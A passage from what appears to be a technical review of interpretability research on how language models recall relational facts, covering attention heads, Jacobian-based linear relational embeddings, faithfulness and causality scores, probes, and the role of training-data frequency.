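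The evidence from a real model is narrower than the general claim. Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten set of facts, and counted the model as knowing a fact if the right token was among its top ten predictions. Their scores also measure only direct contributions, so they miss any effect a head has through later layers. When they replaced the activity of the top relation heads with activity from other prompts, performance did not fall on average, which supports the claim that these heads ignore the subject. Preliminary results suggested that this is less true in larger models.

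If recall consisted only of subject heads and relation heads, it would closely match the form $Ws + b$, with the subject heads supplying $Ws$ and the relation heads supplying $b$. But if the subject heads add the same attributes of France to the sum whatever the prompt asks for, "capital of" and "language of" could share one matrix $W$ and differ only in $b$.

### Does the relation change the matrix?

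The relation can change the matrix if it changes how much each head attends to the subject. For heads in a single layer, and leaving out normalization, their combined operator on the subject is

$$W_r = \sum_h a_h(r)\, W^h_{OV},$$

where $a_h(r)$ is head $h$'s weight on the subject when the prompt asks about relation $r$. Suppose one head's matrix retrieves capitals and another's retrieves languages. A question about capitals could increase the weight of the capital head and decrease the other, giving a different matrix even though neither head has changed.

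This lookup requires information about the relation at the last position, and there is good evidence that it is present there. In *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Wang (2024) identified hidden states at that position that carry the effect of the relation but not of the subject. Transplanting them into other prompts changed which fact the model recalled.

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, looked for the relation in the outputs of individual attention heads. They blanked out two names in a sentence, asked a model to complete the text, and recorded what each head added just before the second name. They then trained a linear classifier to identify which of five relations a sentence expressed, using five examples of each. In four models from the Llama and Qwen families, the classifier was 90–91%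 accurate when the heads' contributions were kept separate and 75–87% accurate when it used the full attention output. Guessing would give 20%.

Accuracy fell to about 65% when the classifier received only what the heads had brought from the last token of the first name. Much of the useful signal therefore came from other words, such as "mother of". The 65% is consistent with the idea that the relation affects what heads take from the subject, but a simpler possible explanation is that the classifier inferred the relation from the type of subject, since only certain things in the sky belong to a constellation.

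The classifier chose among 16 relations, and its performance varied widely between them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99% for "constellation" and 40% for "part of". Precision tended to be lower for relations with many possible objects and for pairs of entities that several relations connect. It was higher when the classifier drew on fewer heads, and also when the example sentences resembled one another. The second pattern suggested that the classifier might be picking up on particular words. Popovič and Färber found strong signs of this in only 5–8% of its errors, but they can't separate the other explanations. Their method also explains the classifier's decision, which may rely on information that the model itself ignores.

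Niwa and colleagues tested the attention weights more directly. They measured how each layer's total attention to the subject's last token was divided among its heads, then changed either the relation or the year in the prompt. Changing the relation altered the division more in every layer of all four models. They also used one set of facts to select the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject was most sensitive to the relation, and tested these heads on other facts. Removing only what these heads carried from the subject's last token changed the model's top answer on 52–67% of prompts, compared with 8–12% for removing equally large contributions from random heads in the same layers.

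This is fairly strong evidence against a single matrix for all relations, and it shows that relation-sensitive heads matter. However, the researchers removed the heads' contributions instead of giving the heads the attention weights they would have had for another relation, so the experiment doesn't show that the change in weights selects the answer. It also tested only facts that can change over time, such as a player's team.

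### What a single map has to summarize

Research on relations as operators usually treats everything between the subject representation and the prediction as one function. Let $f$ map the subject representation $s$, taken at some intermediate layer, to the final-layer vector at the last position, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. An affine map for the relation has to approximate $f$, which involves far more than one attention head. If $s$ comes from layer 15 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the remaining 17 layers apply 544 attention heads and 17 MLP layers at the last position, with 35 normalizations including the one before the unembedding. The subject's vector also keeps changing in these layers, and positions between the subject and the last position can relay information.

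The later MLP layers do more than add a constant. Niwa and colleagues took the signal that the last position receives directly from the year in one prompt and inserted it into the same prompt with a different year. This recovered 37–49% of the difference in score between the two answers, but at most 1% when they froze the MLP outputs at the last position. The MLP layers in their models therefore turned a year into a preference for a particular answer, which goes beyond the general boost to plausible answers that Chughtai and colleagues saw in Pythia. An affine map also has to approximate nonlinear steps like this one.

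It can do so by replacing each nonlinear step with a linear approximation around its usual input. Suppose a head moves $a_h W^h_{OV} s$ to the last position and a later MLP layer transforms it. If the matrix $M$ approximates that layer, this path contributes

$$M\, a_h W^h_{OV}\, s.$$

Other paths pass through more components and give longer products. Adding up the products for all the paths gives one matrix, and the terms that don't depend on $s$ go into the constant. Taking the derivative of $f$ sums over the paths automatically and includes the effect of small changes in $s$ on the attention weights.

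Such an approximation is most accurate near the subject it was calculated for, but the map for "capital of" has to work for every country. If an attention head puts a weight of 0.6 on France but 0.2 on Japan, or if different parts of an MLP layer become active for the two countries, the best matrix will be different for each. One map can still give the right capital for both if the differences are too small to change which token scores highest.

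## Estimating a relation's affine map from a language model

The derivative of $f$ at France gives an affine map that is accurate for vectors close to France's. Hernandez and colleagues averaged the derivatives at eight subjects to get one map for a whole relation. Their 2023 results mainly concern GPT-J, a small and old model by current standards, but most of the later studies discussed below use their method or dataset.

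### Averaging eight derivatives

To estimate the map from countries to capitals, Hernandez and colleagues start with eight countries whose capitals the model predicts correctly. They write a prompt for each country that lists the other seven with their capitals and leaves the eighth country's capital for the model to fill in. The examples make the model more likely to answer with a capital than with another plausible word. For each prompt, they record the subject representation $s_i$ at a chosen layer and the final-layer vector $f(s_i)$ at the last position, from which the model predicts the capital.

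Next they compute the Jacobian $J_i$, which is the matrix of first derivatives of $f$ at $s_i$. The entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the rate at which entry $j$ of the output changes when entry $k$ of the subject representation changes and the rest of the prompt stays the same. In GPT-J the matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and computing all of it takes thousands of passes through the network. It gives an approximation of $f$ for any subject close to $s_i$:

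$$f(s) \approx f(s_i) + J_i(s - s_i) = J_i s + \big(f(s_i) - J_i s_i\big)$$

This is already an affine map, with $J_i$ as the matrix and the expression in brackets as the constant. Each of the eight countries gives a slightly different one, so the last step is to average them:

$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\big(f(s_i) - J_i s_i\big), \qquad \text{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

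The number $\beta$ compensates for a systematic error in $W$. LRE stands for linear relational embedding. Hernandez and colleagues took the name from Paccanaro and Hinton's method, but they add a constant term and don't train the map. To find the capital of a new country, they compute $\text{LRE}(s)$ and apply the final normalization and the unembedding to it, skipping the layers in between.

The method deliberately avoids training, because a classifier trained to read a property from a model's vectors can learn to solve the task by itself, so its success may reveal little about the model. The entries of $W$ come from the model's own computation. Some settings still have to be chosen. Hernandez and colleagues picked the layer for each relation by a grid search. The selected layers ranged from the initial embedding to layer 11 of GPT-J's 28, so $s$ often comes from quite early in the network.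 For capitals, it came from layer 3.

The results don't depend much on the choice of examples or the wording of the question. For most relations, the scores levelled off after about five examples, and four wordings of the question about capitals gave similar results (84–87% agreement with the model). Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* that examples the model gets wrong work as well as examples it gets right. This makes some sense, because the procedure uses the correct answer only in the prompt's list of examples.

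### Scaling the matrix

The averaged matrix $W$ changes the output in roughly the right direction but by too little. Hernandez and colleagues compared the real difference between two subjects' outputs with the difference that $W$ predicts. The real difference was about 2.5 times the predicted one for athletes and their sports, and about 4.2 times for countries and their capitals.

They blame layer normalization. The model rescales the subject representation before using it and rescales the final vector before predicting a token, so changes in the length of the input don't produce matching changes in the length of the output. A small example shows how this can make derivatives too small. Suppose $f$ does nothing except divide a vector by its length, and two subjects have the vectors $(10, 0)$ and $(0, 10)$. Their outputs are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Making $(10, 0)$ longer or shorter has no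 effect on its output, so the derivative there is zero for the first entry and 0.1 for the second. At $(0, 10)$ it is the other way round. The average is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.05 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Moving from the first subject to the second changes the input by $(-10, 10)$, so $W$ predicts an output change of $(-0.5, 0.5)$. The actual change is $(-1, 1)$, and setting $\beta = 2$ makes the prediction match it exactly.

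Other nonlinear steps, such as attention weights or MLP layers, could have the same effect, because derivatives at the subjects will be too small whenever $f$ is fairly flat there and steeper between them. The measurements establish that there is an underestimate but don't identify its cause. They also count against the assumption that Hernandez and colleagues use to justify averaging, that the model's deviations from an affine map have zero slope on average.

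The scaling factor $\beta$ sets how much the subject term, $\beta W s$, affects the output relative to the constant $b$, which is the same for every subject. If $\beta$ is too small, the map tends to give the same answer for every subject. Suppose that for "capital of", $b$ gives Paris a score of 3 and Madrid a score of 2.6, and that for Spain the unscaled subject term adds nothing to Paris and 0.3 to Madrid. Paris then scores 3 and Madrid 2.9, so the map gives the wrong answer. With $\beta = 2.25$, the subject term adds 0.675 to Madrid, raising its score to 3.275, and the map gives the right answer.

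Rewriting the formula shows more exactly what $\beta$ does. Substituting the definitions of $W$ and $b$ gives

$$\beta W s + b = \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_i f(s_i)}_{\text{average output}} + \underbrace{\beta\, \operatorname{mean}_i J_i (s - s_i)}_{\text{difference from the examples}} + \underbrace{(\beta - 1)\operatorname{mean}_i J_i s_i}_{\text{same for every subject}}.$$

The map starts from the average output for the eight examples and adds $\beta$ times a correction for how the new subject differs from them. Rohweder and colleagues use a variant with the constant $b_\beta = \operatorname{mean}_i\,[f(s_i) - \beta J_i s_i]$. This removes the last term, so $\beta$ only controls the size of the correction. In the original version, raising $\beta$ also strengthens whatever the examples' subject terms $J_i s_i$ have in common. The two versions are identical when $\beta = 1$, but otherwise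 they can rank tokens differently.

For GPT-J, the map's agreement with the model depended strongly on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0$, which leaves only the anchor, the map agreed with the model 17% of the time on average across relations. Agreement rose to 43% at $\beta = 1$ and 59% at around $\beta = 2$, then fell slowly to 52% at $\beta = 5$.

Hernandez and colleagues state in both the main text and the appendix of the original paper that they fixed $\beta$ once per model, and they used 2.25 for every relation in GPT-J. Rohweder and colleagues mistakenly write that $\beta$ was fitted separately for each relation. Merullo and colleagues describe the original method correctly and say that they switched to one $\beta$ per relation to avoid putting some relations at a disadvantage. Their worry seems justified, since the measured shortfall differed between relations. The best value also depends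 on the data. Xia and Kalita used $\beta = 7$ for GPT-J because it worked best on their set of relations.

### Agreement with the model

Hernandez and colleagues call their main measure faithfulness. It is the share of new subjects for which the map's top token is the same as the model's own top token:

$$\operatorname*{argmax}_t\, D(\text{LRE}(s))_t = \operatorname*{argmax}_t\, D(f(s))_t$$

Here $D$ is the final normalization and unembedding, and $t$ ranges over the vocabulary. The correct token must therefore score higher than tens of thousands of others, not just the other capitals.

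The test covered 47 relations and about 11,000 pairs. Of the relations, 26 were factual, 8 were based on common sense (such as the colours of fruit), 6 were linguistic (such as past tenses) and 7 reflected social biases (such as the gender a model associates with an occupation). Hernandez and colleagues kept only the pairs that the model completed correctly, so the map's failures can't be due to errors in the model's own completions. They repeated each measurement 24 times with different examples.

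Faithfulness was over 60% for almost half of the relations. It was 98% for comparatives of adjectives, 95% for past tenses and 88% for capitals, but only 21% for company headquarters, 14% for people's mothers, 7% for their fathers and 6% for company CEOs. GPT-J does name some CEOs correctly. The number is 69 in the paper's text, but a table in the appendix gives an average of about 90. Using a different layer or different examples did not fix the CEO map's low faithfulness.

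Some of the high scores are less impressive than they look. The dataset has only 24 capitals, and each trial set aside eight examples, which left 16 countries for testing. The relation between occupations and gender, which scored 98%, has only two possible answers, so guessing would get about half right. The map still beat random guessing on nearly all relations.

The measure also uses only the first token of the answer. Many university names begin with "University of", so the map can match the model without picking the right university. Rohweder and colleagues found an extreme case in the years in which US presidents were born or elected. Their maps at first scored 100% on both relations because their model's tokenizer puts a separate space before a number, and the map and the model were both predicting that space. When they moved the space into the prompt, faithfulness fell to 74% and 79%.

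### What the simpler maps rule out

High faithfulness could have a less interesting explanation than an affine map from subjects to objects. Hernandez and colleagues tested for this by comparing the LRE with four alternatives, and the LRE was the most faithful in every category of relation.

The simplest alternative is to apply $D$ directly to $s$, which is called the logit lens. If this had worked equally well, decoding the vector for France would already have given Paris as the top token, and the operator would have been unnecessary.

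A translation, $s + b$, also did worse than the LRE. Here $b$ was the average difference between the final vector and the subject representation over the examples. A translation can select Paris only if the vector for France already favours it over the other capitals. The poor result therefore suggests that the subject representation generally doesn't encode the answer in a form the unembedding can use, and that the matrix has to convert it.

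Linear regression on the same eight examples also produces a matrix, but it was less faithful than the LRE. Eight pairs of vectors can't determine a matrix with 16.8 million entries, since infinitely many matrices fit them perfectly. A Jacobian contains much more information because it describes how the output responds to a small change in any direction, including directions in which the eight subjects don't differ. The comparison therefore shows that derivatives use eight examples efficiently, but not that the LRE is the best affine map for the relation. A map trained on hundreds of pairs could succeed where the LRE fails.

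The last alternative applied the map to the subject's initial embedding, before any layer had processed it. Faithfulness was low, so the map depends on what the early layers add to the subject representation and is not simply a lookup table from names to answers. This fits the evidence for enrichment. The gender of names and the election years of presidents may be exceptions, since the grid search chose the initial embedding as the best place to read the subject for these two relations.

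Another possible problem is that the subject representation might already contain the relation, especially as the examples in the prompt reveal what the question will be. Hernandez and colleagues therefore took maps estimated from the usual prompts and applied them to subject representations from prompts that contained only the subject's name. The results were similar. So the representation of France must contain most of what the map uses even when the prompt doesn't ask about its capital.

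### Inverting the map to change an answer

A map can predict a model's answers even if the model doesn't rely on the information the map uses. To test whether the model does rely on it, Hernandez and colleagues inverted the map and used the inverse to edit the subject representation. For example, GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", and the edit is meant to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the model outputs "guitar" instead.

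They first run the model on a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and record the final vector $o'$. Let $o$ be the final vector for Miles Davis, and $s$ and $s'$ the two subject representations. If the map were exact for both musicians, subtracting one equation from the other would give

$$o' - o = \beta W (s' - s), \qquad \text{so} \qquad s' - s = \frac{1}{\beta} W^{-1}(o' - o).$$

The anchor cancels out. Adding this difference to $s$ should make the model treat Miles Davis as it treats Cat Stevens, at least for instruments. In practice, Hernandez and colleagues found that they needed a larger change, so they left out the factor $1/\beta$. This made the edits for GPT-J 2.25 times as large as the map implies.

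They also couldn't use the ordinary inverse. In the singular value decomposition, $W$ is a sum of read-write pairs $\sigma_k\, p_k q_k^\top$, and the inverse divides by each strength $\sigma_k$. Suppose $o' - o$ contains an error of 0.1 along a write direction. If the strength of that pair is 5, the error in the edit is 0.02, but if the strength is 0.01, the error is 10. The weakest pairs, which hardly affect the map's predictions, would dominate the edit. The solution is a low-rank pseudoinverse that keeps only the $\rho$ strongest pairs:

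$$W^{\dagger} = \sum_{k=1}^{\rho} \frac{1}{\sigma_k}\, q_k p_k^\top, \qquad \Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

A separate $\rho$ was chosen for each relation, with values ranging from 17 to 243 (68 for capitals). With too few pairs the edit loses useful information, and with too many it picks up noise.

An edit succeeds if the model's top token becomes the first token of the new object. The causality score is the share of edits that succeed. In GPT-J, it averaged 81% across relations, compared with 59% for faithfulness. It was 99% for capitals and only 31% for CEOs, though that was still about five times the faithfulness score for the CEO relation.

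To interpret these scores, Hernandez and colleagues compared the edit with an oracle, which replaces the vector for Miles Davis with $s'$, the vector for Cat Stevens. An edit that approximates $s'$ should do about as well as the oracle, and it did across layers for the relations they examined. They also tried inserting the final vector $o'$ or the unembedding vector for "guitar" at the subject's position. Both behaved differently from the edit and the oracle, so the edit probably doesn't work just by writing the answer into the prompt.

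Causality is usually higher than faithfulness, which makes sense because an edit doesn't depend on the anchor, and the model's later layers process the edited vector and can correct for some of the map's errors. The causality test is also easier in one respect. $W$ consists of derivatives of the model's output, so the directions it identifies are bound to affect that output at least a little. The more informative result is that one averaged matrix can change one specific answer into another for subjects that weren't among the eight examples.

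Relations with high faithfulness also tended to have high causality, with a correlation of 0.84 in GPT-J when Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and rank for each relation to maximize causality. When they chose them to maximize faithfulness instead, the correlation was 0.74. They also selected $\beta = 2.25$ because it gave the best agreement between the two measures; with $\beta = 1$, the correlation was 0.58. Changing $\beta$ affects only faithfulness, since the edits that measure causality don't use it. The two measures are clearly related, but 0.84 is close to the highest correlation the search could find and overstates how closely they would agree without this tuning.

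### Why late layers give worse maps

The quality of the map depends on which layer $s$ is taken from. For athletes and their sports, faithfulness in GPT-J was high from about layer 7 to layer 17 and then dropped steeply. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that early layers gather facts about the subject at the subject's position, and that later layers might replace those facts with information for predicting the next word of the prompt.

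They tested the idea with prompts that omit the relation's words, such as "LeBron James basketball, Roger Federer tennis, Lionel Messi" (each pair on its own line). In these prompts the next word is the sport itself, so the two roles no longer conflict. As they expected, faithfulness kept rising in the later layers.

Both results have a simpler explanation. In "Lionel Messi plays the sport of", attention has to move information from "Messi" to "of". By the later layers most of it has already moved, so changing the vector at "Messi" has little effect on the answer. After the last layer it has no effect, so $W$ is zero and only the anchor is left. When the prompt ends with "Messi", the prediction comes from the same position as the subject representation, so after the last layer $s$ and $f(s)$ are the same vector and the identity matrix is a perfect map. Faithfulness would therefore have to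 fall with the first kind of prompt and rise with the second even if the facts about Messi stayed in place. Hernandez and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their edits become less effective in late layers. By then, information about the original subject has already moved to later positions, which the edit doesn't change.

### The attribute lens

Besides applying an LRE to the subject of a question, Hernandez and colleagues apply it to hidden states from other positions and layers and decode the result. They call this method the attribute lens. It shows what a hidden state contains about one chosen relation, whereas the logit lens shows what token the state would predict next. For the prompt "Bill Bradley was a", a lens for sports gives basketball and a lens for universities gives Princeton. Bradley was a senator who had played basketball and studied at Princeton, though the prompt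 mentions none of this.

They used the lens to look for cases in which a model outputs a falsehood despite having the right information. One set of 11,891 prompts stated a false fact twice, for example that the capital of England is Oslo, and then started the same sentence again. Another set of the same size stated the falsehood once and told the model to repeat it exactly. Without these distractions GPT-J would have given the true answer. With them, it almost never did, but applying the lens to the last mention of the subject often recovered it:

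| How often the true object ranked | first | in the top two | in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output, falsehood repeated | 2% | 33% | 41% |
| Attribute lens, falsehood repeated | 54% | 65% | 71% |
| Model's output, told to repeat | 3% | 17% | 25% |
| Attribute lens, told to repeat | 63% | 73% | 78% |

The lens can apparently still decode London from the vector for England when the model outputs Oslo. This fits the finding that the maps work on subject representations from prompts without context. The gap between the lens and the model's output is largest when only the top-ranked token counts, since the distraction had pushed the true object out of first place almost by design. In the prompts that repeated the falsehood, the true object was among the model's top two tokens a third of the time, so the output gave some sign of the right answer. The lens also requires a user to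 know which relation to look for. It can be no better than the underlying map, so it is of little use for identifying CEOs, where the map works poorly.

### From GPT-J to newer models

Hernandez and colleagues ran the same tests on GPT-2 XL and Meta's LLaMA-13B. Faithfulness and causality were correlated in both, at 0.85 and 0.83 respectively. The models were less consistent in which relations were linear. Rankings of relations by faithfulness had a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, 0.71 between GPT-J and LLaMA-13B, and only 0.58 between GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B.

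Merullo and colleagues applied the method to GPT-J and two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, all of which are open and have public training data. Causality scores again varied widely across relations and were much higher for countries' largest cities than for companies' CEOs. The researchers prefer causality because a map can easily match the answers of a model that gives the same answer to most questions, as partly trained models often do.

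The most recent replication is the one by Rohweder and colleagues from October 2026, which covers 28 relations in seven models. For OLMo 3 7B they report every relation separately, which allows a comparison with GPT-J:

| Relation | Faithfulness, GPT-J (Hernandez and colleagues) | Causality, GPT-J (Hernandez and colleagues) | Faithfulness, OLMo 3 7B (Rohweder and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country, largest city | 92% | 99% | 92% |
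| Country, capital | 88% | 99% | 88% |
| Athlete, sport | 76% | 94% | 95% |
| Country, currency | 58% | 98% | 40% |
| Landmark, country | 36% | 68% | 80% |
| Company, headquarters | 21% | 49% | 54% |
| Person, father | 7% | 28% | 7% |
| Company, CEO | 6% | 31% | 5% |

The highest- and lowest-scoring relations have almost the same scores in the two models, but those in the middle differ a lot. Some of that difference probably comes from the methods. Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and $\beta$ for each relation to maximize faithfulness, using the same subjects on which they reported the score, which makes the OLMo figures somewhat optimistic. The GPT-J figures use a single $\beta$ and layers chosen for causality. Even with the extra tuning, OLMo's map for CEOs did no better than GPT-J's.

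Scores also depend on what counts as correct. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, estimated maps from eight examples and got an average of 41% when they compared the answers with the true object. The 59% of Hernandez and colleagues measures agreement with the model's own output, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

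The variation between relations doesn't seem to be specific to Jacobians. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted affine maps by regression in Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, and also found a much better fit for landmarks and their countries than for companies and their CEOs. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) call the Jacobian a crude approximation and instead train a probe on the model's output probabilities. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) also uses trained linear probes instead of the Jacobian.

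### Word forms without the constant

Relations between forms of the same word are among those the method handles best, and for them the constant term is nearly unnecessary. Xia and Kalita took relations from the analogy test by Gladkova and colleagues, with 50 word pairs for each relation, and estimated maps for GPT-J in the usual way. Decoding $Ws$ without the constant lowered faithfulness by only 5 points, to 90%, on the 14 relations between word forms, compared with 21 points on the other relations. The value of $\beta$ can't explain why $Ws$ works without the constant, because $\beta$ then multiplies the whole output by a positive number, which doesn't change which token ranks first.

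The matrix also handles irregular words. Its top tokens for the plurals of "child" and "woman" were "children" and "women", and its top token for someone who teaches was "teacher", so it does more than add a common ending. Translations, which only add a fixed vector to the representation, did poorly on these relations.

Results for other endings, such as "-ness", are harder to judge because a bare stem counts as faithful if the model's own answer begins with the same token. For some words, the matrix may therefore only need to copy its input. When Xia and Kalita inspected the top predictions for "-ness" nouns, 35 were bare stems (like answering "happy" instead of "happiness") and only 7 were full forms. For plurals, 42 were correct full forms and none were bare stems. Xia and Kalita didn't test whether inverting these maps changes the model's output.

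They found a similar pattern in Llama-7b, which arranges its attention and MLP layers differently from GPT-J, and then tested that model in eight other languages, including Hungarian and Turkish, which build words by stringing many endings together. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone scored 56% and the affine map 68%. For things and their colours, the scores were 19% and 70%. Adding the constant to the subject representation without multiplying by the matrix scored 45% on colours, more than twice the score of the matrix alone, so the constant contributes more to accuracy than the matrix in that relation.

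## Why the maps work for some relations and fail for others

Affine maps work well for capitals and badly for CEOs in both GPT-J and the much newer OLMo 3 7B, so the gap isn't specific to one model. The method may miss a map that exists, or the models may not store every relation in the same form. The scoring could also make some relations look more linear than they are.

### Training a probe instead of taking derivatives

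If the Jacobian method is at fault, another way of estimating the map should succeed where it fails. Valer and colleagues tried this with a trained probe, a small classifier that takes a model's vectors as input. They gave the model a sentence such as "Yesterday, we watched a movie" together with a question about its tense, and recorded the probabilities of "past", "present" and "future". Then they ran the model on the sentence without the question and took the vector $h$ at the last position. The probe has to predict the recorded probabilities from $h$ alone:

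$$p_{\text{probe}}(y \mid h) = \frac{e^{\,w_y \cdot h + c_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\,w_{y'} \cdot h + c_{y'}}}$$

Here $y$ ranges over the allowed answers. The vectors $w_y$ form the rows of a matrix and the numbers $c_y$ form a constant vector, so the probe is an affine map followed by a softmax. Training minimizes the average over sentences of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\sum_y p_{\text{model}}(y)\, \log \frac{p_{\text{model}}(y)}{p_{\text{probe}}(y \mid h)},$$

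which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Faithfulness is less strict, since it compares only the top tokens.

The researchers used four sets of sentences and two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The table gives F1 scores for how well the probe reproduced each model's own top answers from a middle layer. For the baseline, they shuffled the vectors among the sentences before training, so the probe could learn only how common each answer was.

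| Question about the sentence | Sentences | Possible answers | Llama | Llama, shuffled | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which language? | 9,542 | 20 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Which tense? | 10,000 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.36 | above 0.90 |
| Fact or opinion? | 8,090 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| True or false? | 9,123 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.90 |

For Llama, the full distributions also matched closely, with KL divergences of 0.02 to 0.10. The Jacobian method came close to the probe only on the question of truth. On the other three questions, it failed to approximate either model's behaviour, so it seems to miss some linear structure.

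However, the comparison is uneven. The Jacobian maps used five examples, while the probe trained on thousands of sentences, and the two methods needed different prompts. Valer and colleagues also tested values of the scaling factor $\beta$ only up to 5, which was the best value for three of Llama's four questions. A larger value might have worked better, as Xia and Kalita's choice of 7 for GPT-J suggests.

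A probe can succeed for uninteresting reasons. If a model gives the same answer to every sentence, a constant reproduces it perfectly. To detect such cases, Valer and colleagues computed a collapse score,

$$1 - H(\bar p) + \overline{H(p)},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a distribution, scaled to run from 0 (certain) to 1 (evenly spread), and bars denote averages over the sentences. If every sentence gets the same distribution, the two entropies are equal and the score is 1. If the model is certain about each sentence but uses all the answers equally often, $H(\bar p)$ is 1, the average entropy is 0, and so is the score. Gemma scored 0.91 on fact or opinion, so that question gave the probe almost nothing to explain. On tense it scored 0.05.

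A relation can be linear in a model even when the model's answers about it are wrong. Llama's answers about fact and opinion were no better than always choosing the more common label (0.63 against 0.64), yet the probe reproduced them fairly well.

Wording made a modest difference. Asking Llama the language question in Italian instead of English lowered the probe's score from 0.98 to 0.90. Gemma's fell from 0.62 to 0.51 in both Italian and Spanish, but not in Chinese. Replacing "True/False" with "Yes/No" or "Valid/Invalid" barely changed either model's score in the middle layers, though Gemma's varied more in earlier ones. Because each wording has its own answer tokens, and so its own probe, this result doesn't establish that the wordings share one map.

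Valer and colleagues didn't edit the vectors, so their probes show what can be decoded from them but not whether the model uses it. Their questions also concern properties of a sentence and have at most 20 possible answers, unlike a question about a company's CEO. The regression maps of Lu and colleagues are more informative about facts because they don't rely on Jacobians and still fitted CEOs poorly. A better estimator can raise some scores, but it hasn't closed the gap between relations.

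### How often the training data mention a fact

Text about France often mentions Paris, but most companies rarely appear near the names of their CEOs. Merullo and colleagues investigated whether this difference affects how well the maps work. For two OLMo models, they searched about two trillion tokens to count how often each subject and object appeared in the same training sequence, and they estimated maps at eight points during training. For GPT-J, they had to use counts over whole documents.

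Across 24 factual relations, the average number of times subject and object co-occurred correlated with causality at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency and 0.59 for object frequency. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation co-occurred about 1,000 times in OLMo 7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo 1B. These thresholds held at every stage of training, so a relation common enough to pass the threshold within the first 41 billion tokens very probably had a good map by then. The paper's closing claim that frequencies below the threshold will not yield LREs is too strong, because some relations have good maps at lower counts.

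Frequency may determine whether a model knows the facts, but knowledge doesn't fully explain linearity. In the fully trained OLMo 7B, with five examples in the prompt, causality (the success rate of edits with the inverted map) was within 11 percentage points of accuracy on average. The gap was larger for stars and their constellations, which co-occurred only about 21 times on average in the training set. The model named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but edits for this relation succeeded only 44% of the time. So a model can recall rare facts without one consistent linear map for them, and how it does so is an open question.

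Merullo and colleagues also trained a regression to predict how often an object's name occurred in the training data from the quality of the maps. On relations the regression had not been trained on, about 70% of its predictions were within a factor of ten. When a regression fitted on OLMo was applied to GPT-J, 65% of its predictions were that close, compared with 42% for one that used only the model's accuracy and its probabilities for the right answers. Some estimates were far off, such as the one for Boötes, the constellation of the star Arcturus, which was 346 times too high. The regression also did not clearly beat guessing the average when predicting co-occurrences, although co-occurrences predicted the maps' causality better than object frequency did.

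All of this evidence is correlational, and relations that are frequent in text probably differ from rare ones in other ways too. Showing that frequency causes linearity would require retraining the same model on data with different frequencies, which is very expensive. On eight commonsense relations, the correlation was only 0.42, perhaps because co-occurrence counts are a poor measure of how often text expresses a relation such as what a historian does.

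A comparison within one relation avoids some of these problems. Rohweder and colleagues tested a map for capitals in OLMo 3 7B on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The model itself answered correctly for all 22. The map was right for seven of the nine countries from the original dataset, but for five of the 13 that the researchers had added, which are rarer in text. For some of the added countries, the map gave a famous city with a link to the country, such as Paris for Morocco. The numbers are small, but because the relation is the same throughout, a property of "capital of" can't explain the difference.

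Across relations, Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker association with frequency than Merullo's team had. In OLMo 3 7B, faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.46 with co-occurrence and 0.57 with the object's own frequency, whereas Merullo's team had found a stronger correlation with co-occurrence. But Merullo's team measured causality, while the newer study measured faithfulness, which a model's repeated answers can inflate. The newer study also counted documents instead of training sequences, and included relations such as the typical gender of a name, for which co-occurrence means less.

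### What an entity is known for

Rohweder and colleagues favour another explanation, that a relation is linear when its answer is salient for the subject. Under this hypothesis, the representation of France already points strongly to Paris before anyone asks about the capital, while the representation of a company points only weakly to its CEO.

To measure this, they built what they call an entity lens, adapting a method that Wes Gurnee and others had introduced earlier in 2026. For countries, they put several reference countries into the prompt "{} is known for", which doesn't mention capitals or any other relation. They computed the Jacobian $J_i$ for each one at layer 17, about halfway through OLMo 3 7B. Then they applied these Jacobians to the vector $s$ of another country and decoded the result into tokens. The lens has a plain and a contrastive version:

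$$\text{plain: } \operatorname{mean}_i J_i s \qquad\quad \text{contrastive: } \operatorname{mean}_i J_i (s - s_i)$$

The contrastive version removes what the reference entities have in common. For Russia, it should favour "vodka" and "Kremlin" over "Europe", which fits Spain and Italy just as well. But it can also remove the correct answer when those entities share it. For a group of French speakers, the median rank of the token "French" was 47 when the eight reference people were not French, and 665 when they were. The plain version gave median ranks of 64 and 55 in the same two cases.

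The score for a relation depends on how highly the lens ranks the model's own answers. For each subject, Rohweder and colleagues found the rank of the model's answer among all tokens in the vocabulary, then took the median of the log ranks. The typical answer ranked about 7th for capitals and about 32,000th for CEOs. Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the LRE (0.77 for the plain version). The lens uses no information about the relation, which affects the score only through the answers being ranked.

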